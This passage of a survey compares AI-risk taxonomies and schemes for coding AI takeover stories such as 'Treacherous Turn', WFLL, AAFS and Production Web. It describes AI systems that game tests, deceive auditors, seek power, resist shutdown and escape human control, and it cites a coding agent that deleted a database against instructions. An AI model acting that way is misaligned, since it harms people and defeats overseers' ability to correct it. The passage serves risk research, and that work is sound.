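Sorting by accountability is useful mainly because the types call for different remedies. When nobody in particular is responsible, Critch and Russell recommend regulators who can observe how algorithms interact across the whole economy. For technologies that grow beyond what their makers planned, they want systems that take account of how many copies are running, since a bot that harmlessly sends one person to Central Park for lunch would fill the park if a million copies did the same. They propose audits and industry standards against willful indifference, and cryptography to prevent criminals from removing a program's safeguards. Coding a collection of scenarios this way shows who the scenario writers imagine could prevent the harm.

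### Why the tree is exhaustive

Critch and Russell based their tree on the logic of fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every possible failure. The root of a fault tree is the event the engineers want to avoid, and each branch tests a condition, such as whether a part is working. If the branches at every node cover all the possibilities, the endpoints do too. A yes-or-no question, such as whether creators expect a major impact, always meets this requirement. Each path also ends at exactly one type, so the types are mutually exclusive.

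Ordinary fault trees work less well for AI than for machinery. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Nobody can divide a modern AI system this way, and it may fail in ways that no diagram includes. Critch and Russell avoid this problem by asking about people instead of components. Their tree can classify even a failure that nobody has imagined, but we learn almost nothing from the type about how the failure happened.

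Exhaustiveness is also easy to achieve. Critch and Russell point out that one could classify harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. Every harm would fit one of the two types, but the taxonomy would be worthless. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it helps people find new risks or helpful interventions.

Critch and Russell's best candidate for a risk newly revealed by their taxonomy, TASRA, is diffusion of responsibility. They argue that Yampolskiy's pathways, the starting point for the MIT causal scheme, are not exhaustive because they presume that an AI system's creators share one intention. If many systems with different objectives interact, there may be no creator's intent to record. The MIT scheme has the same problem, and coders would probably have to choose "Other" for such a case.

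However, Critch and Russell also describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge in case the other types don't cover everything, which makes it partly a residual code. It applies to both a market crash that lasts minutes and their "Production Web" story, in which automated companies slowly escape human control.

### The flash crash and a self-fulfilling prediction

The market crash really happened, on 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of US shares within minutes. Critch and Russell use this "flash crash" as their example of diffusion of responsibility, and the early official verdict supports them. Bart Chilton, a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US market regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

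The details of the flash crash allow other codings. According to the joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to trade at 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price. Prices collapsed, trading paused for five seconds, and 36 minutes after the program started, prices had almost recovered. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This fits diffusion of responsibility, because programs that were behaving much as usual contributed to a crash. But the selling program belonged to one group, which presumably did not expect to disrupt the whole market. A coder who regards that program as "the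 technology" should choose "bigger than expected".

There was also a deliberate wrongdoer. The CFTC (2016) announced a proposed settlement in which Navinder Sarao, a British trader, admitted manipulating the same futures market on several days, including the day of the crash. How much this mattered is uncertain, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his bogus trades "may have contributed". Even if a coder gave him the main responsibility and treated his trading tools as the technology, the result would not be criminal weaponization. Sarao was probably trying to make money, not crash the market, so the answer to the second question is no, and the coder never reaches the question about intent.

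Critch and Russell's first fictional story, "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", is harder to code than it looks. Scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about a person from public or purchasable data. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year, and courts and regulators try to ban it but fail. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police also use the algorithm, which directs them towards unemployed people because unemployment predicts property crime. The algorithm then learns of the arrests from social media, and the people arrested become even less employable.

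Critch and Russell classify this story as diffusion of responsibility. Yet the first question in the tree is whether a single team created the technology, and the story begins with the scientists who created it. If they were a single team, the coder then needs to know whether they expected a major impact, and the story doesn't include that information. Critch and Russell also remark that the story illustrates how a technology's reach can exceed its creators' likely intentions, which is the idea behind "bigger than expected".

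The word "creators" makes responsibility difficult to code because the question mentions only creation, while the description of diffusion of responsibility also mentions the technology's use. Repurposed technology raises the same problem. Critch and Russell discuss explosive-carrying delivery drones under criminal weaponization, but they list an unexpected use of a research prototype under "bigger than expected". A workable rule is that the creators are whoever last adapted the technology or directed it to the harmful use. The drones then belong with criminal weaponization, and "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism" stays with diffusion of responsibility because many employers and police forces use the algorithm.

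### Applying the tree to scenarios

Even with this rule, most of the types depend on what the creators expected, which stories often omit. The tree covers every harmful event, since the creators either foresaw the danger or did not. But when a story leaves out whether they foresaw it, coders have to record "Not stated" for the second question and can't follow the tree any further.

A long story can also change type midway. For willful indifference, Critch and Russell describe a company, X-corp, whose automated testing system learns to gain users by making them cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, an outside audit can't make sense of the system, and the company carries on. The email assistant's story would have moved from "worse than expected" to willful indifference if the company had noticed the growing anxiety in the third year and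 kept the feature for its profits. Critch and Russell acknowledge that staff who detect an unexpected harm may be unable to change a profitable strategy. It is therefore better to code expectations both at release and when the harm becomes serious.

Willful indifference is an awkward label for developers who know that their work is dangerous and try to make it safe. Critch and Russell begin by quoting a 2023 statement, signed by leading scientists and AI executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a story about a company run by people who hold this view, the answer to the tree's third question is probably yes. If the company means no harm, the tree then leads to willful indifference, however much the company spent on safety. Scenario coders should split this type by whether the creators took serious precautions.

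The order of the questions hides some information as well. Once there is a unified group, the remaining four questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of answers, but only five types are left to hold them:

| Type | Combinations of answers |
|---|---|
| Bigger than expected | 8 |
| Worse than expected | 4 |
| Willful indifference | 2 |
| Criminal weaponization | 1 |
| State weaponization | 1 |

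Not all 16 make sense, since creators who expect a substantial risk to society can hardly expect no major impact on it. But the tree misses some real differences, because it distinguishes states from other creators only when they intend harm. Suppose a welfare ministry's fraud detector wrongly stops payments to a million families, and a start-up's lending app wrongly ruins a million credit ratings. If both creators expected their systems to do good on a large scale, both stories are coded as "worse than expected". A researcher could code a hundred scenarios without noticing that none of them involves a government blunder.

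We can avoid this by treating the five questions as separate variables and answering all of them for every story. We code expectations and intentions as "Not applicable" when there is no unified group. This is less convenient than giving each story a single code, but it leaves far more cells in which to look for gaps.

Even five variables omit much of what distinguishes AI scenarios. None of the questions is about the AI system's own goals. Critch and Russell discuss systems that deceive their users or resist being switched off, but they put them under "worse than expected", which also includes ordinary products with bad side effects. The variables also omit speed and reversibility. The flash crash and the discrimination in "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism" are both diffusion of responsibility, but the crash was over within the hour and the discrimination has no foreseeable end.

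The tree starts from a societal-scale harm, so it leaves out benefits. In the story of the advice chatbot, users report large benefits during a six-month trial, but the story's type does not reflect them. A future without a societal-scale harm cannot be coded with the tree. Adding the question "Does AI cause societal-scale harm?" at the top would at least give those futures a value.

### Sorting by the source of harm

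Shorter lists sort harms by source rather than by who is accountable. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds "structure" to the familiar categories of accident and misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three. The table shows roughly how these categories correspond to one another and to the types in the tree.

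| What happens | Critch and Russell | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to do harm | Criminal or state weaponization | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| A system or its operators make a mistake | Bigger or worse than expected | Accident | Organizational risks | Malfunctions |
| An AI system pursues its own goals | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | Accident | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions |
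| Competition makes people take risks | Diffusion of responsibility | Structure | AI race | No category |
| Widespread use changes society | Diffusion of responsibility, or bigger than expected | Structure | AI race | Systemic risks |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They object that both ideas direct attention to the last step before the harm. A structural perspective also covers how technology changes people's incentives and how incentives affect decisions about technology. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. According to a prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring about the war even though the railways worked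 as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" uses Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 to show that an accident can have structural causes, so structure isn't a separate category of risk. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

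The categories in this list therefore overlap, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim that they cover every risk. Reserving "structure" for cases in which incentives matter most would reduce the overlap, but *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with Jess Whittlestone, warns that such a category would have vague boundaries. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter takes the post to mean that harm from negligence falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular was at fault. Two coders who disagree about where negligence belongs would code the same story differently.

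The list works better as three yes-or-no variables. The Uber crash would then be "yes" for accident and structure and "no" for misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also in effect give a coding rule for structure, in which coders ask whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one person or organisation had behaved differently. Coders can often answer this from the plot alone, even when the author doesn't say what the creators expected. The structural variable could also cover good outcomes, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest thinking about benefits the same way.

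Hendrycks and colleagues cover only catastrophes. Their categories are malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, which they match, citing Yampolskiy, with intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes respectively. They present these as the main sources of catastrophic risk, not a complete list. "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism" has no obvious place among them even if it grew into a catastrophe, because nobody in it is malicious, no race drives events, no developer has an accident, and the algorithm is not beyond anyone's control as a rogue AI would be.

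The four categories also overlap. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, somebody leaks its AI system, and a malicious person obtains it. Three categories apply here, and coders can keep them all by recording their order, as in "race, organizational, malicious", which also preserves some of the plot. A scenario in which a person deliberately releases an uncontrollable AI agent is harder to code. They discuss this under malicious use, although the result is a rogue AI.

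The main reason to choose this list is that it has a category for AI systems that pursue their own goals. In a story called "Treacherous Turn", a company tests a new system thoroughly and keeps training it until it passes. The system has learned only to behave well in tests, and it retains a goal of self-preservation. Once shutting it down would be extremely costly, it begins to secure its hardware and act against human interests. This story falls under "worse than expected" in the tree, as the email assistant does, but under rogue AIs in this list. The email assistant may fit there too, because Hendrycks and colleagues include proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a flawed measure of success too far, and that describes the email assistant quite well. Coders can separate the two stories by using the subheadings, which distinguish proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking and deception. The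 overview also contains illustrative stories for each category, so coders can practise on cases with a published answer.

Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers, with advice from experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated. They divide eight risks among three categories:

- **Malicious use:** criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
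- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects of widespread deployment on the labour market and on human autonomy.

They state that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, manipulation comes under malicious use, but the discussion of it includes people becoming dependent on AI without anyone intending it, which could equally come under human autonomy.

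The omissions are partly deliberate. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. An empty category may therefore reflect an editorial decision, so anyone who uses this list should note the edition. The term "systemic" also needs care, because the European Union's AI Act applies it to models that pose risks of large-scale harm, whatever the mechanism.

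Bengio and colleagues review what researchers know about each of the eight risks and where data are lacking, so a coder who uses this list can check how much of a scenario extends harms that already occur and how much depends on future capabilities. The list is less useful for telling catastrophes apart. Loss of control is a single entry, defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That code could apply both to a system that escapes from a laboratory overnight and to one that gains its power over twenty years as officials hand it one decision after another.

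## Coding AI takeover scenarios

In two 2021 posts, Clarke and Martin compare seven published stories of AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable to humans make the most consequential decisions about the future. Their comparison distinguishes an overnight escape from a twenty-year handover of control. They had found it hard to tell how the stories were related and what each one assumed. In the first post, they sort the stories by a few variables. In the second, they change some of the assumptions to produce new stories, which is an example of researchers using a scheme to fill gaps.

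### The seven stories

In the classic "brain-in-a-box" scenario, a single AI system rapidly becomes better than humans at every task, in a world much like today's, and takes over before anyone can respond. In one version, it pursues the objective its developers trained it on, such as maximising production, which is a poor guide to what people want. In the other, it pursues an arbitrary goal it picked up during training.

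"Flash economy" is also fast but involves many systems. It comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). A company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build autonomous organisations that broker deals for profit. Within a year these organisations have improved their own software, influenced the news and started building free houses. The most powerful then divide up the Earth and cover it with factories, until humans no longer have the farmland, water and air they need.

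The other five stories are slow. Two come from *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), and researchers usually call them WFLL 1 and WFLL 2. In WFLL 1, companies, police forces and governments give more and more work to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes. The targets gradually diverge from what people care about, and humans lose the ability to steer society without noticing when it happens. In WFLL 2, some systems learn to seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them gain it. During a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, automated systems fail one after another, and the influence-seeking ones become impossible to remove.

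*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), or AAFS, describes AI systems that try to make the world look good to human judges. People catch some of the deceptions, such as a factory's AI colluding with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and patch each problem as it appears. Eventually the systems seize control of the sensors and cameras that people use to judge them, and kill or disempower everyone who might interfere.

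Critch's "Production Web" begins with software that automates the work of managers. Companies that adopt it outcompete those that don't, and soon the most automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mainly with one another. They replace their remaining staff and give them generous retirement packages. They also switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Consumers enjoy so many cheap goods that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to shut down. The companies then use up the resources that humans need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

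The last story is "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage", which Kokotajlo proposed in 2019. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a soft takeoff roughly as AI being like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In this story, many AI systems spread through the economy, but one of them buys more computing power, improves itself faster than its rivals and gets so far ahead that it can defeat them all.

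### Three key variables and six others

Clarke and Martin distinguish the stories by three variables, including speed and polarity. Speed is whether AI capabilities jump much faster than past progress would suggest. Polarity is whether one AI system takes over (unipolar) or many do (multipolar).

Alignment records where the undesirable goal comes from. In outer misalignment the training objective is wrong, and in inner misalignment the system learns a goal other than the training objective. Suppose a city trains a policing system to reduce reported crime. If the system intimidates victims so that they stop calling the police, it is outer-misaligned, because it is doing what the city trained it to do. If it has learned the goal of keeping itself running, and fights crime only so that the city won't replace it, it is inner-misaligned.

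They list six further variables that are useful for thinking about takeovers:

| Variable | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Agency | Whether the systems have large-scale goals and can carry out long plans on their own |
| Generality | Whether the systems are capable in most fields or only a few |
| Competitive pressures | How far incentives to deploy dangerous systems cause or worsen the catastrophe |
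| Irreversibility mechanism | When and how the takeover becomes irreversible |
| Homogeneity | How similar the systems are to one another |
| Interactions | Whether the systems coordinate or come into conflict |

Any coding scheme for takeovers should include the irreversibility mechanism, because it shows how long people had to act. In "Brain-in-a-box" the point of no return is an intelligence explosion, in which the system improves itself at an accelerating rate. In WFLL 2 it is a crisis that leaves people vulnerable, which can come before any intelligence explosion. WFLL 1 has no such point, so this variable needs a value for gradual loss of control.

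### Eight cells, one of them empty

The three key variables have two values each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Clarke and Martin describe every story in enough detail to place it in a cell, but the grid below and the conclusion that one cell is empty are inferences from their descriptions, not claims they make.

| Speed and polarity | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, unipolar | Brain-in-a-box (outer version) | Brain-in-a-box (inner version) |
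| Fast, multipolar | Flash economy | Empty |
| Slow, unipolar | Soft takeoff | Soft takeoff |
| Slow, multipolar | WFLL 1, AAFS, Production Web | WFLL 2 |

No story describes a sudden jump in capabilities that produces many inner-misaligned systems, though such a future seems possible. In "Flash economy", a fast takeoff remains multipolar because the jump takes several months and developers share the software. WFLL 2 explains how influence-seeking could arise in many systems at once. In a story that combined the two, a laboratory could publish a breakthrough in training, a dozen companies could copy it within weeks, and each company's system could learn to protect itself and hide the fact.

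It is less clear whether the missing story would add anything. Clarke and Martin doubt that the type of misalignment makes much practical difference in "Brain-in-a-box", because a system that can easily seize power will do so either way. It could matter more with several systems. They suggest that in WFLL 2 the point of no return would come earlier if the systems happened to learn similar goals or were good at cooperating. The systems in "Flash economy" spend a year making people richer, partly because their training objective is production and exchange. Systems with arbitrary goals would have less reason to do this, so people might notice the danger sooner, or have less time to respond. These possible differences make the empty cell a plausible gap.

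Clarke and Martin treat outer alignment as a continuum, and they separate the three stories in the fullest cell by how badly the training objective matches what people want. The match is best in WFLL 1, worse in AAFS, and worst in "Production Web", where the companies don't even seek human approval. A worse match brings the point of no return forward and makes early accidents more likely. The grid loses this distinction because it has only two values for alignment, so a coder should add a variable for how well the objective matches what people want.

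### How firm the codes are

Which cell is empty depends on how we interpret one story, "Flash economy". Clarke and Martin code it as outer-misaligned because its organisations maximise production and exchange. But Critch offers this only as a loose description of their objectives, and says the true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters. If training had given the organisations some other goal, the story would fill the empty cell and leave its current cell empty. A safer conclusion is that the collection contains only one fast, multipolar story.

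The two slow, unipolar cells also depend on a single story. "Soft takeoff" fills both because its system could be misaligned in either way, but a coder following a strict rule would record "Not stated" and leave both cells empty. Kokotajlo later found an important flaw in one of the key arguments for this story. The story is still possible, but the flaw is a reason to want a second example.

Speed is also ambiguous because a slow rise in capabilities can end in a fast takeover. WFLL 2, for example, is a slow story whose final collapse may be very quick. Researchers also disagree about what counts as fast. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) defines a change as fast if it takes minutes to a couple of weeks, and slow if it takes months or years. Under that definition, "Flash economy" would be slow, and the grid would have no fast,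 multipolar story.

The same paper breaks fast takeoff into a chain of conditions and distinguishes three routes through it. An AI system may gain access to an existing dangerous device, such as a weapon behind a weak authorisation barrier. It may do its damage entirely through computers, where it can learn and act quickly. Or it may need to invent a new physical technology, in which case slow real-world testing prevents a fast takeover however intelligent the system is. Coding the route as well as the speed would therefore help.

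The alignment variable is the hardest of the three to apply. Christiano warns that we can't clearly distinguish a system whose proxy goal breaks down from one that was never pursuing the proxy. He also treats the two parts of *What failure looks like* as interacting problems, because the influence-seeking systems of WFLL 2 can emerge in the world of WFLL 1 and push it into sudden collapse. A coder could reasonably code them as two stages of a single scenario. In the discussion of AAFS, Christiano says he has no precise definition of inner or outer alignment and considers purely outer misalignment one of the least realistic parts of the story.

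Deciding what counts as one story is also difficult. Critch tells "Production Web" in several versions. In one, companies automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In a third, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. "Flash economy" is a fourth version, with a faster timetable. Critch argues that competition produces roughly the same result whoever takes each step, so the differences between the versions matter less than the process they have in common. Clarke and Martin treat the first three versions as one scenario and the fourth as another, which makes sense for a grid that records speed. A coder interested in competition might count all four as one.

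### Four characteristics and four new stories

In their second post, Clarke and Martin look at the social and technical assumptions behind each takeover. They use four characteristics:

- **Crucial decisions:** the specific human choices that a takeover requires, such as releasing a dangerous system.
- **Competitive pressures:** the strength of the incentives to deploy AI despite the danger.
- **Takeover capabilities:** how powerful the AI systems must be to seize control.
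- **Hackability of alignment:** how far people can correct misbehaviour with short-term fixes.

The table summarises how they apply the last three. In every story, the crucial decisions include developing advanced AI, and in most of the slow stories they also include large-scale automation and an inadequate response to warning signs.

| Story | Competitive pressures | Takeover capabilities | Hackability |
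|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | Unimportant after release | Enough to win from almost nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time for fixes |
| Flash economy | Enough for the first release | Enough to win from a strong position | Possibly fairly high, but with little time |
| WFLL 1 | Enough to continue deployment | None, as people hand over control | Moderate |
| AAFS | Enough to continue deployment, with significant pressure to fix errors | Enough to win from a strong position | Lower than in WFLL 1 |
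| Production Web | Strong, with no real pressure to fix small errors | Enough to win from a strong position | Similar to WFLL 1 |
| WFLL 2 | Strong | Enough to win after a crisis | Low |
| Soft takeoff | A race between projects | Enough to defeat rival AI systems | Too low for the leading project's fixes to work |

These characteristics involve a trade-off that the grid doesn't show. Fast scenarios require AI to improve too quickly for anyone to react, while slow ones need a reason why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years. Clarke and Martin use two historical comparisons to judge whether that is realistic. Since 1945, nuclear powers have fought wars without using their nuclear weapons, even when these might have given them a temporary advantage, which suggests that people can show restraint when a technology is dangerous enough. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse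 effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions continued. Restraint with AI depends largely on whether early failures hurt the companies responsible or mostly everyone else.

Hackability, the extent to which short-term fixes work, is most dangerous at intermediate levels. Fixes succeed on weaker systems, so people become confident and hand over more power, and the fixes then fail on stronger systems. If fixes always work, there is no catastrophe, and if they never work, a series of early accidents may persuade people to stop. Coding hackability only as "high" or "low" would leave out the intermediate case.

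Clarke and Martin created four new stories by changing the characteristics. They state which values they set for the first two in the table below, but readers have to infer the changes in the other two from their descriptions.

| New story | Based on | What changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft takeoff by narrow AI | Soft takeoff | Very low takeover capabilities are enough | A system only slightly ahead of its rivals exploits one weakness in society, for example through manipulation or cyberattacks |
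| Compounding Disasters | AAFS | Very strong competitive pressures, very incompetent decisions and very low hackability | Accidents cause so much damage that AI systems can take over a weakened world |
| Automated War | AAFS | Military competition, automated command and a flaw that testing doesn't reveal | Systems that pursue their countries' goals misjudge one another and fight destructive wars |
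| Failed Production Web | Production Web | AI systems exploit one another instead of cooperating | Fraud between automated companies turns into physical conflict that kills humans as a side effect |

"Soft takeoff by narrow AI" fills a gap that Clarke and Martin pointed out in their first post, where they asked for more stories about capable agents with narrow abilities. The scenario's plausibility depends on how vulnerable society is. One view is that an AI system would need a large share of the world's resources to defeat everyone else. The opposing view is that people have gained enormous power starting with very little, as Hitler did in the twenty years after 1920.

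"Compounding Disasters" shows that a story generated from variables may not match the values chosen for them. Clarke and Martin set hackability very low, but say that alignment might be easy to hack in this story and that nobody tries because the damage is already too great. The strong pressures and poor decisions are therefore enough to produce the plot. Their coding of "Production Web" is also inconsistent, because their table compares its hackability to WFLL 1's and their discussion compares it to AAFS's. A coding scheme would need a written definition for each level of each variable.

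None of the four new stories fills the empty cell in the grid, because all of them are variations on slow takeover stories. This is probably because of the characteristics Clarke and Martin chose to vary. Competitive pressures and hackability have little effect when a takeover is over before anyone can respond, so changing them mainly produces more slow stories. Even if each of the four characteristics had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and Clarke and Martin say they describe only some of the possibilities they found. To fill gaps systematically, a researcher would have to go through all the combinations and record why some make no sense.

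### What the seven stories have in common

All seven stories involve highly agentic, generally capable AI systems, so agency and generality never vary. Clarke and Martin consider takeover by non-agentic systems implausible because such systems are worse than humans at planning. They leave open whether non-agentic systems could cause an existential catastrophe in some other way. Both variables are still worth keeping, since assuming narrow AI instead of general AI has already led to one new story.

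Catastrophes in which AI systems follow their operators' intent fit the grid badly. In "Automated War", the systems represent their operators' goals well, so neither outer nor inner misalignment is a good code, although the operators can't make them stand down. In Critch's simpler story, "Flash War", two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. The catastrophe is fast and involves more than one system, but no AI system seeks power or gains it. The alignment variable needs a third value, "follows operators' intent", and the scheme needs a separate variable for whether AI systems end up in control.

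The grid also can't record another difference between the two versions of "Flash War". In one, the monitoring systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, they misinform people who have instructions to retaliate. Mengesha and colleagues have a suitable variable, autonomy, which records whether a human must approve the consequential action. They use it for cyberattacks and concentrations of power but not for loss of control, where it would be just as useful.

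Finally, none of the stories ends well, because the definition of takeover excludes good endings, but some of the source material contains better outcomes. Kokotajlo originally argued that one project could become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. He imagined that people who had successfully aligned their AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. Coding only the takeover omits this possibility. It also omits the free houses in "Flash economy" and the cheap goods in "Production Web", which are a large part of why nobody stops the machines.

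The endings also differ in severity, which none of the three key variables records. Humans may survive with little power in WFLL 1, but they die out in "Production Web". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in many places and some could adapt even to a global disaster. An author has to show why intervention, survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. Coders could record which of these barriers each story addresses, and would probably find that many stories explain the final step to extinction only briefly.

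### Newer classifications

Recent work adds variables for how people respond. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, Kendiukhov argues that most takeover stories pit a brilliant AI system against a reasonably competent civilisation. He wants more stories in which a moderately capable system wins because people are careless. For example, a government might order a laboratory to switch off its safety filters, or a company might reject a safety technique because it raises costs by 2%.

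Kendiukhov says that extremely low-competence scenarios don't seem to exist, but "Compounding Disasters" comes close, at least in outline. Competence is hard to code from a text. Kendiukhov counts the forecast *AI 2027* among the stories with relatively competent people, but a commenter replies that co-author Kokotajlo doesn't think it portrays a competent US government. Coding governments, AI companies and the public separately would make such disagreements easier to resolve.

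Other researchers classify loss of control by how bad it is and whether people can recover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They use two variables: severity, which is how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From these they derive three degrees:

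| Degree | Definition | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of maximum severity, such as extinction | 4 |

The boundary between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a US national risk assessment. Stix and colleagues convert damage into a score with the formula

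score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that $550 trillion, their figure for the worst scenarios, scores 100. The threshold scores 62 and the cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. But they use the same estimate for both severity and persistence, so every scenario has equal scores on the two variables. Their graph therefore can't show a terrible event that people stop within an hour, or a minor one that never ends. They acknowledge that the two aren't always equivalent and invite others to find better measures.

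Stix and colleagues found no scenarios below the threshold and conclude that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small events. The absence could also be a gap in the scenarios, since small events clearly happen. Stix and colleagues themselves cite a coding system that wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing. Perhaps researchers don't find such incidents interesting enough to write scenarios about.

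Their method also affects which catastrophes appear. They point out that extinction is easy to price, so it may be overrepresented among the concrete scenarios. They exclude positive outcomes by definition. They also exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, which would rule out a story like WFLL 1. They group the 12 scenarios by outcome, such as a pandemic or war, because most have several cascading mechanisms that they could not separate consistently. Anyone coding causes from similar texts may have the same problem.

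*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first divides scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It then divides the costly ones into adversarial cases, where an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental cases, where humans lose control through structural causes such as overdependence. It also defines three severity classes, with responses ranging from closer monitoring to shutting down power supplies.

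Coding the seven takeover stories by the last point at which people could have regained control is more informative than coding them by their endings, because almost all the endings would count as "impossible" and Gruetzemacher's taxonomy would not distinguish them further. Coded this way, "Brain-in-a-box" and WFLL 2 are adversarial, while WFLL 1 is accidental. This distinction is often easier to apply than the one between inner and outer misalignment, because we can usually tell from a story whether a system resists people, but not always how it acquired its goals.

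Recoverability also depends on preparation. Gruetzemacher argues that measures such as physical switches for shutting down energy infrastructure could make recovery costly rather than impossible. Two stories with the same AI system could therefore have different codes if only one society had installed the switches. He also mentions a framework by Whittlestone and Hobbs that treats misalignment, corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction) and empowerment as conditions for loss of control. Empowerment would separate systems that people put in charge from those that start with no power.

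*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises stories of gradual disempowerment, in which harm accumulates without a sudden takeover, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Coders could add a variable for interruption, with values for a pause, a chip shortage or a war. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 military coup in Chile, which its leaders coordinated covertly. Coders could therefore also record how many warning signs people see, since a sudden takeover is harder to prevent if nobody expects it.

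The most systematic classifications come from safety engineering. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how control of a system could fail and lead to an accident, even if no part breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) codes each failure by the life-cycle phase, the hazard, the control action that went wrong, the cause, and the feature of AI behind it. In one entry, regulators set inadequate safety limits because AI develops faster than regulation.

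*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to generate scenarios. A language model worked through every unsafe control action in a simple system, using four classes of scenario, and produced about 250 results. These were too specific to be useful, so a second instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general patterns. In one, overseers stop checking an AI system's outputs because it has performed well in the past. This procedure covers combinations far more thoroughly than Clarke and Martin's. However, each pattern describes only a failure of control, so someone would still have to write the events that lead from it to a takeover.

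## Coding technical causes and testing categories on experts

Alignment is the hardest variable to code in the takeover grid, because stories seldom make clear whether the training objective was wrong or the system learned some other goal. In 2022, members of the AGI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a literature review that defines these two faults more strictly. They used the definitions to sort ten threat models, which are arguments about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. A threat model can explain both with very little plot, so a coder may find less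 to code in it than in a scenario.

### Two axes from DeepMind

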